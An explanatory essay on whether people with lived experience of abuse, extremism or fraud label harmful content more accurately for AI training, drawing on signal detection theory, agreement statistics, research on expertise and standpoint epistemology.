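# Does direct experience of abuse, extremism or fraud make people better at labeling harm for AI training?

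## What a harm label is, and what would make one more accurate

A harm label is a person's recorded judgment of whether a text, an image or an AI model's output is harmful, or how harmful it is. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, labelers or raters. A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, and it picks up the threats, scams and propaganda they contain. Harm labels are one of the main tools developers use to train that out of the model.

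Much of the labeling falls to crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks through an online platform. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) observe in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a review of the ethics of such work, that those who commission the tasks often choose workers by quality scores rather than by their knowledge or experience. Someone who has lived through stalking, extremist recruitment or fraud may recognize it sooner than someone who hasn't. But a person can label differently without labeling better, and the two are easy to confuse, partly because "better" has no clear meaning until someone says what a harm label is supposed to be right about.

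### From a judgment to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on human labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, annotators rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people have judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

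*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a procedure in which each judgment consists of a prompt, two replies from the model, and a crowdworker's choice of the more helpful or the more harmful one. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), gives more detail, reporting that crowdworkers tried to coax bad behavior out of a chatbot and picked the more harmful of the replies it offered. The researchers threw out pairs on which a worker had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a worker's certainty that a reply was dangerous counted for no more than a mild preference. The developer then fits the reward model so that the replies people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)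 explains this calculation in full.

Developers also use harm labels to train safety classifiers, which screen text going into or coming out of a model, and as the standard in tests of finished models. They now have language models do some of the labeling, usually from a written policy.

Rare knowledge can be lost when annotators' judgments are combined. If two annotators in ten recognize a phrase as a threat and eight do not, a majority vote records the phrase as harmless. Labels are also less settled than a finished dataset makes them look. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from an existing safety dataset that a strong safety classifier had gotten wrong, and 27.5% of them switched between "safe" and "harmful". That selection surely makes the figure higher than it would be for ordinary prompts, but borderline prompts are where one would hope that experience helps.

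### Accurate about what?

In one sense, a harm label is accurate if it matches what a platform's or AI company's written policy implies for the item. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook checked its labelers' decisions on bullying against the judgment of an expert in applying the policy. The expert's judgment served as the answer key, a standard fixed independently of the annotators being compared. Having suffered bullying gives no obvious edge at this task, and it might even get in the way if the policy leaves out something that a victim knows to be cruel. Bakalar and colleagues treat such an omission as a fault in the policy rather than the labeling, and they want people with lived experience to have a say in how the company weighs one harm against another. On that view, experience should inform the writing of the rule more than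 its application.

A label can also be right or wrong about a fact, such as what a coded phrase means inside a movement or whether an investment offer is a scam. The answer doesn't depend on the policy or on anyone's feelings. Coyne notes that judging factual matters typically takes some credential, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. Direct experience is one plausible source of such a credential.

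A label can instead describe how affected people react, in which case the answer key would be a survey of those people. Coyne points out that an annotator can contribute to such a survey either by being good at detecting what the community thinks or simply by being one member of a representative sample. The difference matters because a woman who says a post insults her is the best authority on her own reaction but can be quite wrong about what most women think of the post.

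These standards often lead to different labels for the same content. A courteous scam message, for example, offends nobody and may break no rule against abuse.

Researchers disagree about whether hate speech is subjective. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that people have very different beliefs about what is hateful and that there is no single objective truth. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) reply in *Subjective Isms?* that this view confuses hate with offence. On their account, offence is an experience, and only the person who has it knows its degree. An American, for example, is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag. Hate depends instead on whether a statement draws on a stereotype about a group. Stereotypes belong to a culture rather than to an individual reader,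 and scholars can observe and catalog them. For example, the claim that women need to be protected may seem kind to many readers, but it rests on a stereotype of women as inferior.

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a sentence is sexist. For Röttger and colleagues, the annotators may just hold different beliefs. Cercas Curry and colleagues would say that at least one of them has missed something, probably the one without the relevant lived experience, and they think no set of guidelines can make up for a lack of that experience.

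The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. If hate is a cultural fact, labels of it can be accurate, but it does not follow that the targets of hate are the people who label it accurately. Showing that would take an answer key based on something other than the targets' own answers; otherwise the targets are right by definition. Cercas Curry and colleagues move toward such a key by proposing to ask annotators whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group, since researchers could check the replies against what they know of the culture. They also concede that the borders of such concepts are fuzzy and that researchers often work on cases at those borders. "Is this hateful?" may combine a question that has an answer (does the post invoke a stereotype?) with one that doesn't (is it bad enough to count?), in which case each side is right about part of it.

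### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

Whether an annotator labels something as hateful depends partly on how the task is worded. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labeling, which invites annotators to give their own view, from prescriptive labeling, which asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. The better choice depends on the labels' purpose. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

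They ran a small experiment to show the contrast. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered that second question with only a short definition. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the group giving personal views reached 0.20, the group with detailed guidelines 0.78, and the group with the short definition 0.15. Asking people to apply criteria did not by itself raise agreement. Without detailed rules, annotators seem to have fallen back on their own views.

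This is directly relevant to RLHF. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's researchers say that they did "not define what 'harmful' means" and let the people attacking the model decide for themselves, which is descriptive labeling. Under such instructions annotators report their personal views, and apart from careless mistakes, none can be more accurate than another. Choosing annotators therefore means choosing whose views to collect. Even good guidelines have gaps, as Röttger and colleagues admit, and there annotators again have to rely on their own judgment.

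Many researchers who favor collecting the different views call their position perspectivism. They hold that differing labels on subjective tasks can all be legitimate, and that developers should keep them rather than average them. In the weak form, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines it, developers recognize that annotators differ and may give some of them more weight, but still settle on one label per item. In the strong form, they keep and study the whole spread of labels. Usage varies, and in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), "strong" means that the finished model's output should also reflect the different perspectives. *Position* (2026), which argues that every "ground truth" is a human construction, allows that some variation comes from inattention or insufficient expertise. A perspectivist can therefore accept that on some items a person with experience is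 right and the others are wrong, though nobody has a clean test for identifying those items.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names three causes of disagreement between annotators, each with its own remedy. If annotators misunderstood the task, they need better training. If the policy is ambiguous, the developer should rewrite it. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't make clear whether someone may quote a slur to teach about it. If annotators hold different values, the developer has to deliberate about whose values to build in. Majority voting doesn't distinguish between these causes. The list doesn't separately cover disagreements that arise because one annotator knows something the others don't, such as what a certain number means in neo-Nazi slang. Direct experience would matter most in those cases.

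### Sensitivity and threshold

Even if an answer key exists, counting right answers is a poor way to judge whether annotators with experience label harm more accurately than those without it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement that can go wrong in several ways. The item may be hard, the annotator may be tired that day, or the annotator may have a stable tendency. In their example of a stable tendency, an annotator with medical expertise always marks as true the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while another annotator always marks it false. They also count a habitual lean toward one answer as a stable tendency. So if people with direct experience consistently labeled differently from others, that would show that the difference comes from the annotators, but not whether it reflects knowledge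 or a habitual lean.

Signal detection theory can measure separately how well an annotator tells harmful posts from harmless ones and how readily they call a post harmful. In this theory, an annotator reading a post gathers evidence that it is harmful, and says "harmful" if the evidence passes a threshold, which is lower for annotators who say it more readily. Harmful posts produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, though the ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between these two averages in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that the annotator is better at telling the two kinds of post apart.

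Lloyd and Hugenberg give a medical example in *Beyond bias*. Doctors treat Black patients' pain less aggressively than white patients' pain. They may demand more evidence before believing a Black patient, which would be a higher threshold. Or they may be worse at telling mild from severe pain on a Black patient's face, which would be a lack of sensitivity. In the second case, some Black patients would get too little treatment and others too much, and urging doctors to treat more readily would not fix the problem.

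Computing d′ takes two proportions, as Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, show for yes-or-no judgments about sentences. The hit rate H is the share of harmful posts that the annotator calls harmful. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless posts that the annotator calls harmful. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.05 becomes −1.64.

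Take 1,000 posts of which 100 are harmful, and three annotators.

| Annotator | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Percent correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 91.5 | 1.90 |
| B | 80 | 126 | 85.4 | 1.92 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 93.5 | 2.49 |

B catches 20 more harmful posts than A but also raises 81 more false alarms. Their d′ values are practically the same, so B labels differently from A but is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. B would seem the better judge to anyone who looked only at the harmful posts. If A became readier to say "harmful" and raised 126 false alarms, A would catch about 79 harmful posts. C catches as many harmful posts as B with no more false alarms than A, which no shift of A's threshold could produce.

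Percent correct is misleading here because it puts A six points above B, although they are equally good at the task. Nine in ten posts are harmless, so false alarms weigh heavily in the score. An annotator who never labeled anything harmful would score 90%, which is higher than B's score.

Under a formula given by Bakalar and colleagues, A labels a post harmful once the chance that it is harmful reaches about 29%, and B does so at about 12%. These thresholds would make sense if missing a harmful post were 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm for A, and about 7 times as bad for B. Neither threshold is an error. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, in summarizing the theory, that people adjust their threshold to the consequences of hits and false alarms. Someone who has suffered because of a missed warning therefore has an understandable reason to choose B's threshold.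 A developer could in principle get B's threshold from A by instructing A to flag more, but that wouldn't give A C's advantage. If direct experience produces people like C, accuracy is a reason to recruit them, but if it produces people like B, the case for recruiting them depends on whose judgment of how bad each kind of error is should count.

Real annotators seem to vary both in how accurate they are and in how inclined they are to tag a post as hate speech. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) studied 109 annotators labeling tweets that may or may not be misogynistic, and found that political leaning, personality and sexist attitudes affected both.

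The usual formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and Bakalar and colleagues warn that it is misleading when posts fall into plainly harmful, plainly harmless and truly ambiguous groups. A low d′ may mean that the posts were hard to judge or that the annotator rushed. d′ also depends on the mix of posts. Adding 900 birthday greetings to the example, none of which A flags, raises A's d′ from 1.90 to 2.21 with no gain in skill, so d′ is a fair way to compare annotators only when they have labeled the same posts. Most importantly, d′ is calculated from the answer key, so any errors in the key also distort d′.

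### Agreement is not accuracy

Where no answer key exists, researchers tend to report how far annotators agree with one another. A raw percentage is hard to interpret, because some agreement happens by luck. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances and agree on 70. They would agree on 54 by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.16 divided by 0.46, or about 0.35. The correction is larger when one category is rare, as harmful posts usually are. If two people each put 95% of items in one category at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average.

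Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with rating scales and with missing labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers make ten yes-or-no judgments and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095, barely above chance. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

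Neither measure compares the labels with the truth. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If ten outsiders all read a coded threat as a joke, they agree perfectly. Adding someone who knows the code lowers agreement but improves the labels as a set. In data on hate speech, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found combinations of annotators and targeted groups with kappa above 0.75 and a large bias, though these biases were infrequent. It also found combinations in which people disagreed a good deal but their errors canceled out. Using kappa to compare an annotator with an answer key still leaves the problem with thresholds. In the example above, A would get 0.54 against the key and B only 0.45.

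Low agreement doesn't prove that people are bad at the task, either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 0.40 is a common minimum. Alpha, another agreement measure, was −0.203 on one factor. They diverged most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third attended to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect principled differences and not error. The interviews support the claim that the differences were principled, but a principled clinician can still be wrong about which reply would help a suicidal person. The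 study has no record of how any patient fared, so it can't show whether one of the three was right more often.

### Belonging, having lived through it, and being good at spotting it

The phrase "lived experience" tends to cover several properties: belonging to a group that a kind of harm targets, having direct experience of the harm as a target or participant, and being skilled at recognizing it. A person may have some of these without the others. A Jewish annotator may never have come across the slang of online antisemites, while a non-Jewish man who spent years in a neo-Nazi group recognizes it immediately. A scholar may have learned the slang entirely from archives.

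Researchers often use membership in a targeted group as a proxy for direct experience because it is easy to record, and it is somewhat informative. Díaz and colleagues note that women suffer more sexual harassment online than men, so a panel of women will probably include more people who have experienced it. But they caution that relevant experience "does not always fall along demographic lines", and cite work in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned models. Cercas Curry and colleagues, who insist on the importance of lived experience, also grant that belonging to the targeted group is "not necessarily sufficient".

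Knowledge of a subject does not always lead to better labels either. Díaz and colleagues describe a finding that experts reading medical texts were more likely than laypeople to say, wrongly, that a passage stated a link between two medical facts, because they already knew the link was true and read it into the text. A fraud victim could similarly read fraud into a clumsy but honest sales pitch. That error would be a false alarm in the terms of the worked example, and a study that counted only the scams people caught would miss it.

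A convincing test of direct experience would record the experience itself, compare people who have it with people from the same group who do not, and score both against an answer key that neither set of people wrote. Most datasets record only group membership, such as gender. If the women in such a dataset label more messages as harassment than the men do, it could be because more of them have been harassed, because they have a lower threshold, or because women share a norm whether or not they have been harassed. Data on gender alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

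## Theories of when experience gives knowledge that others lack

Whether living through a harm makes a person better at recognizing it is part of a broader question about when experience turns into skill. Psychologists have studied this question in firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers, and sociologists have studied it in physicists and blind people. Philosophers have argued about whether people at the bottom of a society understand it better than people at the top. Hardly any of these researchers were thinking about content labeling, but their answers are specific enough to apply to it, and they don't all agree.

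### Intuition as recognition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is a joint account of when intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of fire companies. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed most of the time.

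Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, defined intuition as recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, which brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that she notices a friend looks tired. This kind of skill requires cues that reliably go with whatever the person is trying to judge, and a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

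In one neonatal intensive care unit, nurses could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers discussed particular incidents with them and compiled a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later research confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a course for new staff.

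Ideally, an annotator who has lived through stalking or extremist recruitment would do roughly the same, noticing something real that the guidelines leave out. But once someone had written down the cues the nurses used, newcomers could learn them too.

By contrast, decades of trading give a stock trader no useful patterns to recognize, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict how it will do. Long-term political forecasting seems equally hopeless. Kahneman and Klein cite a roughly fifteen-year study in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

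People can't tell by how sure they feel which situation they are in. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure after each interview that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he continued to feel sure of them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy because it often depends on how consistent the evidence is, not how good it is. An annotator who is certain that a message is a threat may have recognized a real threat, or may just have a coherent story about the message. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to give a crowdworker's strong and mild preferences the same weight in training.

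In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) emphasized the task rather than the person. In his review, experienced livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors performed well, while experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed badly. Livestock judges and grain inspectors repeatedly examine things that don't change much, and they can find out whether they were right. Psychiatrists and intelligence analysts judge changing human behavior, often without learning the outcome.

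Harm labeling has some features of both kinds of work. A post doesn't change while it is being judged, and an annotator sees many of them. But the annotator is judging human behavior and almost never learns whether a label was correct. Even specialists may disagree, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did about replies to suicidal users. Shanteau drew his contrasts from occupations whose record he already knew, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as laws.

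Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of his lists. Auditors can be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. If they are right, a person who has lived through a harm will be good at some labeling decisions and ordinary at others, even within the same kind of harm.

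Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions. Most of the evidence for this, however, comes from professionals, who usually get far more practice than someone who has been through a harm once.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Frequent feedback isn't enough if it is misleading. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, in contrast to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching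 a 'wicked' game?*, repeats Hogarth's examples of a meteorologist, who learns in a kind environment because they soon find out whether it rained, and an emergency-room physician, who learns in a wicked one.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which they use what they learned. Learning is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. They illustrate the ways this can happen with a manager who hires people by their score on a test:

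- The manager hires only high scorers, and so never sees how low scorers would have done.
- The local university lowers its admission standards, and the pool of applicants changes without the manager noticing.
- The people hired get excellent mentors and do well, whatever the test was worth.
- The manager goes by something unrelated to performance, such as looks.

More experience doesn't necessarily help with any of these. A manager who has hired only high scorers for thirty years still hasn't seen how low scorers would do in the job.

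People with direct experience of a harm learn about it in their own lives but label examples in somebody else's dataset, so what they learned could easily fail to fit the data. An especially relevant example from Hogarth and colleagues is the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever hurt them before and so never get the later experiences that might have corrected a bad first impression. Someone who stops opening messages from strangers after repeated abuse, for instance, can't find out how many of the unopened ones were friendly.

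Better feedback can sometimes fix a wicked environment. In Hogarth and Soyer's experiments, people who watched simulated outcomes of chance processes, one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A developer with a good answer key could similarly tell annotators after each practice item whether they were right, which might help those without direct experience as much as those with it.

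### A target of abuse, a former extremist and a fraud victim

For someone who has been through abuse, extremism or fraud, these psychologists' conditions amount to three questions: how many cases the person came across, whether they found out which of their suspicions were right, and whether the cues they learned still hold for the items they will label. None of the psychologists set out to study people with such experience.

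Targets of online abuse differ greatly in how many abusers they have encountered. A politician who has received abuse daily for years has seen thousands of messages from hundreds of senders. Someone stalked by a former partner may have seen as many messages, all from one man. They can probably interpret his messages very well, and can recognize from a photograph of a street corner, which would mean nothing to anyone else, that he has been outside their office. Little of that knowledge helps them judge messages between strangers.

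Targets of abuse only sometimes find out whether they read a message correctly. Some senders show what they meant by following up with something worse. But often the sensible response to a nasty message is to block the sender, and then the target never finds out whether it was a threat or a stupid joke.

A target can also learn a cue correctly but misjudge messages because they carry over old expectations about how common abuse is. Suppose a sneering phrase is three times as common in hostile messages as in harmless ones. If half the messages in a target's inbox are hostile, a message with that phrase has a 75% chance of being hostile. In a dataset where only one message in ten is hostile, the chance is 25%. A target who still judges the phrase by the rate of hostility in their inbox will wrongly flag many harmless messages in the dataset.

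A former (someone who has left an extremist movement or a gang) probably had the best conditions for learning. Over years in a movement, a member has thousands of conversations in its slang. Feedback was probably quick, since other members would notice when a newcomer misused a code word. A former can tell ordinary jokes from those used to test recruits.

Former extremists have seen less of the innocent use of their movement's symbols. Inside a neo-Nazi group, the number 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", but in a dataset it may also be a birth year or a player's jersey number. Former extremists are in a similar position to the manager who has only seen high scorers at work. Their knowledge of cues also goes out of date. Movements change their slang, sometimes to get past moderators, so someone who left ten years ago may not know the current terms. Their expertise will also be fractionated, meaning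 that they are skilled at some judgments but not others. They may know exactly what a recruiter's message means but have no idea which of its readers will turn violent. Violence is rare and may come years later, so even people in the movement had little chance to learn what predicts it.

Of the three groups, fraud victims have the worst conditions for learning from experience. Many have experienced only one fraud or a few. Once the money is gone, they know they were defrauded, but they find out late and still don't know which of, say, two hundred affectionate messages should have warned them. If they then turn down every unexpected offer, they won't learn which of those offers were honest. Fraudsters also have a strong incentive to drop a cue once people have learned to look for it.

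A bank's fraud investigator who sees hundreds of cases and hears how they ended comes much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even without having lost money to fraud. A few cases can be enough when a cue is strong. As Kahneman and Klein point out, a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. One fraud may permanently teach somebody that a tax office never asks for payment in gift cards. But people who have never been defrauded can learn a cue that clear from one line in the guidelines.

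### Taking part and talking with those who do

People also learn from cases they haven't experienced themselves. The fire commanders Klein studied built their skill partly by imagining fires and talking about them. A woman who has been harassed a few times but belongs to a support network may have heard about hundreds of other incidents, including how they ended.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have built a theory of expertise around this kind of talk. They think a person becomes an expert by joining a community's social life and absorbing its tacit knowledge, which members can use but mostly couldn't write down. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes contributory expertise, which belongs to people who do the work of a field, from interactional expertise. Interactional experts have never done the work, but they have talked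 with practitioners for so long that they can discuss it fluently and judge it soundly. Collins acquired his interactional expertise by spending decades among gravitational-wave physicists.

In these terms, a former extremist has contributory expertise in extremism, and a researcher who has talked with extremists for ten years may have interactional expertise in it. Fraud victims are harder to place because they took part in fraud only as victims, perhaps only once, and so haven't had the long immersion that either kind of expertise requires.

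Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with the imitation game. A judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which one has the relevant experience and which is pretending. In one test, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to a fellow physicist and to Collins, a sociologist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

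The group tests are more relevant here. Blind people usually passed as sighted, while sighted people rarely passed as blind. Collins reports the difference as 86% to 13%. Color-blind people also passed as people with normal color vision. In an interview excerpted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins explains that they had been immersed in the language of color perceivers all their lives. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that, overall, judges in these early games couldn't distinguish people well socialized in a group's language from those who also had the practical experience, but could pick out people without that socialization.

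For harm labeling, this result suggests that ordinary outsiders lack some knowledge, as sighted people do when they try to talk like blind people, but that they could acquire it without living through the harm if they spent long enough among people who had. The boldest version of the theory, Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with the most interactional expertise possible would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that uses language alone, which arguably includes labeling text.

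The evidence does not fully support this hypothesis, and Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that it may be wrong and is hard to test. The physics game banned mathematical questions, and the researchers edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways. More importantly, passing shows that someone can talk convincingly, whereas an annotator has to understand what other people's words mean. In the late 1980s, Collins tested something closer to the annotator's job. He tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who were pretending to be women. Collins and Evans blame a noisy design, but also suspect that men and women are quite good at imitating each other. With a better design, both male and female judges did better than chance.

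Collins reports that white people in South Africa did much better at understanding black people than black people did at understanding white people. The blind and sighted results might lead one to expect the less powerful group to understand the other better, and other scholars had argued for that pattern in the United States. Collins and his colleagues were still looking for an explanation.

Collins and Evans are also wary of giving experience too much credit. Their main example is parents who saw their child develop signs of autism shortly after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination. These parents had vivid experience and an enormous stake in the matter, but no expertise on whether the vaccine had caused the autism, because they had seen one case, had no way to compare it with others, and didn't know which scientific papers the specialists took seriously. They were experts on their children,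 though, and would have been the right people to ask about when the symptoms began. Experience can therefore qualify someone to answer one question but not another. Collins and Evans add that real expertise can expire, and mention two scientists whose outdated knowledge influenced South Africa's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women.

Other scholars want a broader concept. A research group at the University of Waterloo, in *Interactional Expertise*, sees a chance to legitimize scientifically relevant knowledge held by people whom nobody would otherwise call experts. Collins and Evans fear that this would certify anyone with a strong view. They propose asking how long the person has been immersed in the talk of the relevant community, and whether the definition ever excludes anybody. Both questions are useful for assessing an annotation project that advertises its labelers'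 "lived experience". But the two sides are partly talking about different things. Ordinary people often have something to contribute because of what they do. In one well-known case, sheep farmers knew about sheep, and Collins and Evans agree that scientists should have listened to them.

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is the philosophical tradition behind much of the enthusiasm for lived experience. It came out of Marxism and the women's liberation movement, according to the introduction to an interview in Jacobin, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022).

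1. People's social position affects what happens to them, what they need to pay attention to and whom they talk with, and so it affects what they are able to know.
2. Disadvantaged people regularly meet certain workings of their society that advantaged people can ignore. A woman who walks home alone has to learn which remarks tend to lead to being followed, while a man who has never been followed has no need to.
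3. Disadvantaged people therefore tend to know some things better, above all about how their own disadvantage works.
4. They have this knowledge only if they have worked out what their experiences mean, often together with others. The position by itself doesn't supply it.
5. Research should take all this into account.

The philosopher Alison Wylie argues that people who live under domination may know different things from those who are better placed, or may know some things better, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. She rejects the idea that a marginalized position automatically makes anyone know better. If it did, it would be hard to explain why some people sincerely believe the ideology that keeps them down. Understanding the experience takes work, which the women's movement called "consciousness raising". Women compared experiences and discovered that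 what had seemed to be private troubles followed a pattern.

The first two steps are hard to deny, and they fit the psychology well, though not perfectly. A person's position determines which cases they meet, and comparing experiences with others supplies some of the feedback that their own experience doesn't. But a group that compares experiences may confirm a real pattern or strengthen a shared mistake, and its members could feel equally sure in either case.

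#### Does the advantage come from oppression itself?

The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people have an advantage in knowledge because they tend to have more relevant experiences than others and more motivation to understand them. Dror calls this advantage contingent, because someone else who gathered the same evidence and cared as much could know the same things. The one exception is for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like, where the advantage comes from the lived experience itself and others could never have it. On this view, privileged people can't excuse their ignorance by saying that they were in no position to know.

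Cercas Curry and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that no guidelines can make up for missing lived experience. Some philosophers also hold that being socially dominant is a severe handicap in understanding oppression. Collins and Evans are closer to Dror, since they think long immersion can substitute for taking part. Dror's view seems more plausible for knowing what a coded insult means, because the meaning is a public fact that people do learn from others. His exception applies to judging how frightening a message would be to someone who has been stalked, where the experience may well matter in itself.

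An advantage that outsiders could acquire by learning still matters in practice. A developer has to hire from the annotators available now, and if most outsiders haven't done the learning, it helps little that they could have. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, raise the possibility that oppression also brings an affective advantage, one involving emotion. A reader's sudden dread at a polite message might be an example, if the dread picks up on something the reader can't name. But dread is an intuition, so under Kahneman and Klein's conditions it would be worth trusting if the person has had the chance to learn when it was justified.

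#### Who gets into the room?

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò does not dispute standpoint theory's basic claims, but he objects to the habit of applying them by deferring to whichever member of a disadvantaged group happens to be present. He describes a journalist who offered to hand him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. The story concerned a poor, segregated community unlike those where either of them had grown up. Táíwò is a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he observes that the same background that made his life unlike the lives in the story also made him likely to receive the offer.

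He argues that people reach influential circles through schools, visas and jobs that filter out most of those worst affected by an injustice, so the group members who get in tend to be unrepresentative. Deferring to them can then contribute to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda.

Annotation projects also filter who takes part, even though they are far less elite. Annotators need a computer, knowledge of the platform's language, free time and the ability to tolerate reading abuse for hours. A woman who left the internet because of harassment is unlikely to be among them. If a project recruits women in the hope of finding people who have experienced harassment, the women it gets may have experienced less of it than those who stayed away. Group membership, already a loose proxy for experience, would then be an even weaker one.

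Táíwò concedes that the person to whom others defer may well know more than anyone else present, that deferring is often better than what went before, and that it responds to a real history of people being ignored. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post from Cardiff University, defends a middle position, that there are good reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people without deferring to them completely. It also allows social position to serve as a proxy for whatever produces the advantage in knowledge when nobody can observe that directly. This is a fair defense of a developer who knows only annotators' gender, but it is less help to one who could have asked them whether they had been harassed.

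Táíwò instead proposes building institutions that find things out, and he gives the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example. The city switched its water source in April 2014. A month later, residents reported that their tap water was discolored and smelled alarming, but the state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, maintained that it was safe. The agency later left two contaminated samples out of a report, which brought the reported lead levels within the legal limit. Residents worked with independent scientists, handed out sampling kits to their neighbors, and proved the report fraudulent.

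The residents noticed the danger before the officials would admit it, and without them, perhaps nobody would have looked. But they couldn't see or smell how much lead was in the water, and it took laboratory tests to measure it. Similarly, people with direct experience of harm might be most valuable to labeling for pointing out items that need a closer look, even when somebody else has to check whether they are right.

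### What the theories predict

Direct experience should improve an annotator's sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones, when telling them apart depends on a cue that most people don't know. The annotator must also have encountered the cue many times, found out what it meant, and learned it recently enough that its meaning hasn't changed. The clearest case is an annotator who left a movement last year and is labeling items that use its coded slang.

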